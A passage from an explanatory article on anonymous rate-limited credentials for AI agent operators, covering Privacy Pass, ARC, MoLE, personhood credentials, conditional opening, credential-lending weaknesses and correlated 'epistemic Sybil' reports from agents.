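2. The site checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list of tags from the current period.
3. If the tag is new, the site adds it to the list and serves the agent. If it is already there, the site refuses.
4. When the period ends, the site deletes the list.

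Suppose a shop allows 100 uses an hour and an operator has 30 agents. The operator's software gives each agent three counter values and keeps the other ten for agents that run out. Agent 7 gets 19, 20 and 21. If agent 8 uses 19 by mistake, its tag is identical to agent 7's and the shop refuses it. If the operator starts another 300 agents, all 330 share 100 tags, because nobody can produce a valid proof for a counter value of 101.

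At the end of the hour the operator gets 100 new tags that look unrelated to the old ones. Its tags also differ from site to site, so two sites that compared lists would find no matches. The limit therefore applies to each site separately, and an operator that visits 1,000 sites can use 100,000 tags an hour. To cap the total, the sites would have to accept one common set of tags and share a list of those already used.

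### From electronic cash to the IETF

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of this kind. It lets users authenticate anonymously up to *n* times per period, whereas an earlier scheme allowed only one use. The paper adapts the system from electronic cash, whose designers had to stop people from spending a digital coin twice.

Their system can also reveal the identity of anyone who reuses a tag. In simplified form, the site picks a random number *R* for each use, and the user must reply with

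*D* = *ID* + *R* × *K*,

where *ID* is the user's identity and *K* is a secret value that depends on the period and counter. One reply reveals nothing about *ID*, because *K* could be anything. Two replies with the same *K* reveal both. If *R* = 3 gives 41 and *R* = 5 gives 55, then *K* = (55 − 41)/2 = 7 and *ID* = 41 − 21 = 20.

If an operator runs 30 agents, a bug that gave two of them the same counter value would expose the operator's identity. Because that penalty is harsh, Camenisch and colleagues offered a version that tolerates occasional reuse of a counter value.

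Privacy Pass (Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) is simpler. A visitor who passes one check gets several single-use tokens to show instead of solving more CAPTCHAs. Apple's Private Access Tokens use the same approach. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains how one version keeps the tokens anonymous. The user disguises a message *m* as *m*·*r*ᵉ mod *N*, where *r* is random and *e* and *N* form the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the disguised message, and the user removes the disguise from the signature. Any message could have produced the number the issuer saw, so the issuer can't recognise the token later, even with unlimited computing power.

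Single-use tokens run out, and the user has to go back for more. With anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC), a client can instead show one credential up to a fixed number of times without the showings being linkable to each other. Yun and Wood of Apple and Faz-Hernandez of Cloudflare specified the mathematics in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026). The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC but stopped work on it on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. That draft expired on 3 September.

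Quantum computers are already a concern for privacy because someone could record credentials now and use a quantum computer to link them years later. Forgery is less urgent because an attacker can't forge anything until the computer exists, which Patton thinks could be as early as 2029.

Attention has moved to *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a proposal from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare staff. An "anchor", such as a company where the user has an account, gives the user an endorsement. The user exchanges it for a credential from a "moderator", which controls access to a site. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts made the endorsement, but not which one. It can raise or lower the credential's allowance in response to the holder's behaviour without learning who the holder is.

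Rescorla and Barnes based the April version of their bot scheme on ARC and the July version on MoLE. In the July version, an operator uses a one-time tag only once per site and period to get a credential with a usage limit, so it doesn't have to produce a computationally demanding proof for every request.

This design is less convenient for fleets. A MoLE credential works once, and the moderator then issues a replacement, so 30 agents sharing one credential have to take turns. If a site challenges two agents at once and only one can answer, the site has some evidence that they share an operator. Agents with separate counter values don't have this problem.

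None of this is ready for general use. The IETF has created a mailing list to discuss MoLE, but no working group has adopted it. The draft's section on measuring how much abuse comes from each anchor is still a note to the authors. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their scheme has not had significant security analysis. They also note that MoLE's one-time tag doesn't seem to include the site's identity, which could prevent an operator from using one endorsement at several sites. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare plans to deploy MoLE at scale as the standards mature but has given no date.

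### One per person, but how many per company?

An anonymous limit depends on an issuer that can stop operators from enrolling twice. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed an issuer that would give each person at most one credential. The credential would show a website that its holder is a real person without revealing who. The person would have a different pseudonym at each service, and the services could not link the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help. The researchers also suggested that people could use these credentials to vouch for their AI agents.

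The best-known credential of this type is World ID, from Tools for Humanity. Biometric Update reports that it has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person, so the guarantee of one credential per person may be weaker for the rest.

Trusted Agent Delegation, a proposal for agents from Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, lets a website choose to require no identifier, an identifier that lasts one session, a stable account identifier, or a unique identifier that stays the same everywhere. The last option would make it hardest for an operator to return under a new name, but it would also let sites track people, which Adler and colleagues wanted to avoid.

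Being a person is also a poor test of whether a visitor is welcome. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that sites want some bots and don't want some people. A company's agents may be legitimate, but issuing one credential per person doesn't settle how many uses the company should have. A firm with two employees may run a useful search engine, while one with 10,000 may need only a few agents.

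Rescorla and Barnes would let anchors vet organisations instead, for example by checking that a company exists or charging it $100. But a site has to give everyone with the same anchor the same limit, because it can't tell them apart. If the furniture shop needs 100 uses an hour and a search engine needs 100,000, a limit high enough for the search engine would give the shop a thousand times what it needs. A separate anchor for large operators would allow two limits, but if it had only 20 customers, a site could narrow each visitor who uses it down to those 20 companies.

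A fee may not stop a determined company from enrolling many times through shell companies. If each credential allowed 100 articles an hour, downloading a million articles in eight hours would take 1,250 credentials, or $125,000 at $100 each. But the credentials would keep working, and over 30 days they would allow 90 million downloads from the same newspaper, at about 0.14 cents each, and as many again from every other site that accepted them.

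### What the site gives up

As with an ordinary rate limit, a site can calculate the minimum number of credentials in use from the number of valid tags, but not the maximum or the number of agents.

Rescorla and Barnes accept that a site can't use their credentials to audit a particular bot or keep a list of banned ones. They also warn that some patterns of misuse become harder to detect, such as bots trying stolen passwords on many accounts. For example, a romance-scam agent that sends five messages an hour would stay well below the limit. The dating site could delete its profile, but the tags would not show that the same operator had come back with a new one.

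The site could ask for a little less anonymity. If the software leaves out the period and counter and calculates *F*ₖ(site), the operator has one permanent pseudonym there. The dating site could then ban the operator for good without learning its name, and no other site could recognise it. But the site could also link everything the operator's agents do there, which may matter more on a medical site than in a furniture shop.

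The credential hides the operator from the site but not from the vendor, so an investigator could still plant markers and ask the vendor to search its logs for them. It also doesn't hide IP addresses or software fingerprints, so a company or a private person with an unusual set-up may still be linkable.

### Letting an authority open a tag

A scheme could keep operators anonymous by default and let an authority identify one after serious harm. Chaum and van Heyst introduced the basic idea in 1991 with group signatures. Any member of a group can sign on its behalf, and only a designated authority can find out which member signed.

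1. With each tag, the operator's software sends the operator's name, encrypted so that only the authority can read it. It also proves in zero knowledge that this is the name the issuer checked.
2. The site stores the encrypted name with its record of the visit.
3. If the agent does harm, the site sends the authority that record and evidence of the harm.
4. If the authority accepts the evidence, it decrypts the name.

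The software has to encrypt the name differently each time. Otherwise the encrypted name would itself be an identifier that sites could use for tracking.

The main objection is that the authority can open every tag, not just those linked to harm. Anyone who stole its key could identify the operator behind every visit any site had recorded, including visits from years earlier. A government could also order the authority to reveal who had been monitoring the police. The encryption would also have to resist future quantum computers, or it would have the same problem that ended work on ARC.

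It isn't clear who should hold the key. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open internet as a setting where agents interact with no central governing authority. Five organisations in different countries could each hold part of the key, and opening a tag would take any three of them. No government or thief could then open a tag alone, but three of the organisations could still do so improperly, and the operator might never know.

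Camenisch and colleagues' reuse penalty needs no authority, but it identifies only people who exceed the limit, so a fraudster who stays within it remains anonymous. For reading public web pages, a cap prevents most of the harm, so the risks of an opening key seem hard to justify. The case for one is stronger for services that let agents move money or contact strangers, although banks already have to identify their customers.

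### Renting other people's allowances

Credential lending is probably the most serious weakness of an anonymous limit. Each secret allows 100 uses an hour at each site, so an operator that borrows 50 other people's secrets gets another 5,000. Copying its own secret to more agents gains it nothing, because every copy draws on the same 100 tags.

Many unused tags would be available to borrow. Suppose an issuer has 10,000 customers, and 50 of them visit a particular shop in a given hour. The other 9,950 each have 100 unused tags for that shop, or 995,000 in total. The owners lose nothing by lending them, so they might accept a small payment. If each charged $5 a month, an operator could rent 1,000 credentials for $5,000 a month and use them 100,000 times an hour at each participating site.

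Operators can also trade allowances without paying. Rescorla and Barnes note that two clients that use different sites can help each other exceed their limits. If one wants only news and the other only shop prices, each can lend the other its unused allowance, so both get double their own.

Schlesinger and colleagues give the general rule that a malicious user with *E* endorsements, who can make *X* requests before a site withdraws a credential, has a total access of *X* × *E*. They propose that anchors limit how many endorsements each user gets. This helps against a user who enrols repeatedly, but not against one who rents endorsements from people who each have only one.

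Anonymity makes rented credentials harder to detect. If an operator rented 1,000 ordinary accounts, a site could look for identical posts or accounts that always act together. With anonymous tags, the site can't tell which requests came from the same credential.

Putting the secret in a phone's security chip would stop the owner from copying it, but the owner could still rent out access to it through an app that receives the operator's requests and returns valid tags. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed in 2001 to tie all of a person's credentials together, so that anyone who shared a website credential would also share their bank credential. That might deter people from handing over the secret, but not from selling individual tags. Requiring a face scan for every use would be more effective, but agents could not work while their users were asleep.

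Legitimate delegation creates the same difficulty. MoLE would let an agent present its user's credential, and the moderator can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent is acting. A company that runs agents for a million people might hold all their credentials, and could use any allowance they leave unused for its own purposes. The limit would then apply to each of those people, not to the company.

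Conditional opening could discourage credential owners from lending if they knew that an authority might trace harm back to them. But it would identify the lender, and investigators would still have to find out who had rented the credential.

### Separate operators with the same evidence

Even a perfectly enforced limit of one vote per operator would not make the votes independent evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, one analyst has read the firm's accounts, another has seen its bank payments, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three got their arguments from the same credit-rating report.

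Suppose a firm initially seems as likely to default as not, and each independent prediction of default is four times as likely if the firm will default than if it won't. Three independent predictions raise the odds of default to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If two of the three only repeat the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The predictions could be worded identically in both cases, so a reader can't always tell from the wording alone which probability is right.

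Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received:

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Θ is the unknown fact, *Z* is the new report, *R* is the set of earlier reports, and *I* measures how much *Z* reveals about Θ once *R* is known. The definition doesn't mention operators, so thirty honest people whose agents all summarise the same article can produce epistemic Sybils without any Sybil attack.

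Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that read synthetic documents. A simple method combined the agent's reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same evidence, it did so only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the 32 reports came from 16 separate pieces of evidence.

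Removing similar reports didn't solve the problem. When Bara changed how the reports presented their evidence, the number of groups that a duplicate-detection method found changed by about 1.4. When the number of underlying sources varied fourfold, the number of groups changed by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Repeated readings of the same evidence also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. In a simple statistical model, *m* reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

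*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. With a correlation of 0.7, 30 reports are worth about 1.4, and no number of further reports could raise that above 1.43. Agents from different operators could have the same problem if they run the same model on the same source.

A platform that allocates votes or free trials should still count operators, because votes and trials are meant for separate parties. A platform that is predicting whether a firm will default should ask where each agent got its information. If one operator runs two agents, and one has read the firm's accounts while the other has interviewed its suppliers, the platform might give both a lot of weight. It might give very little to the thirtieth summary of the same credit report, even if each summary comes from a different operator.
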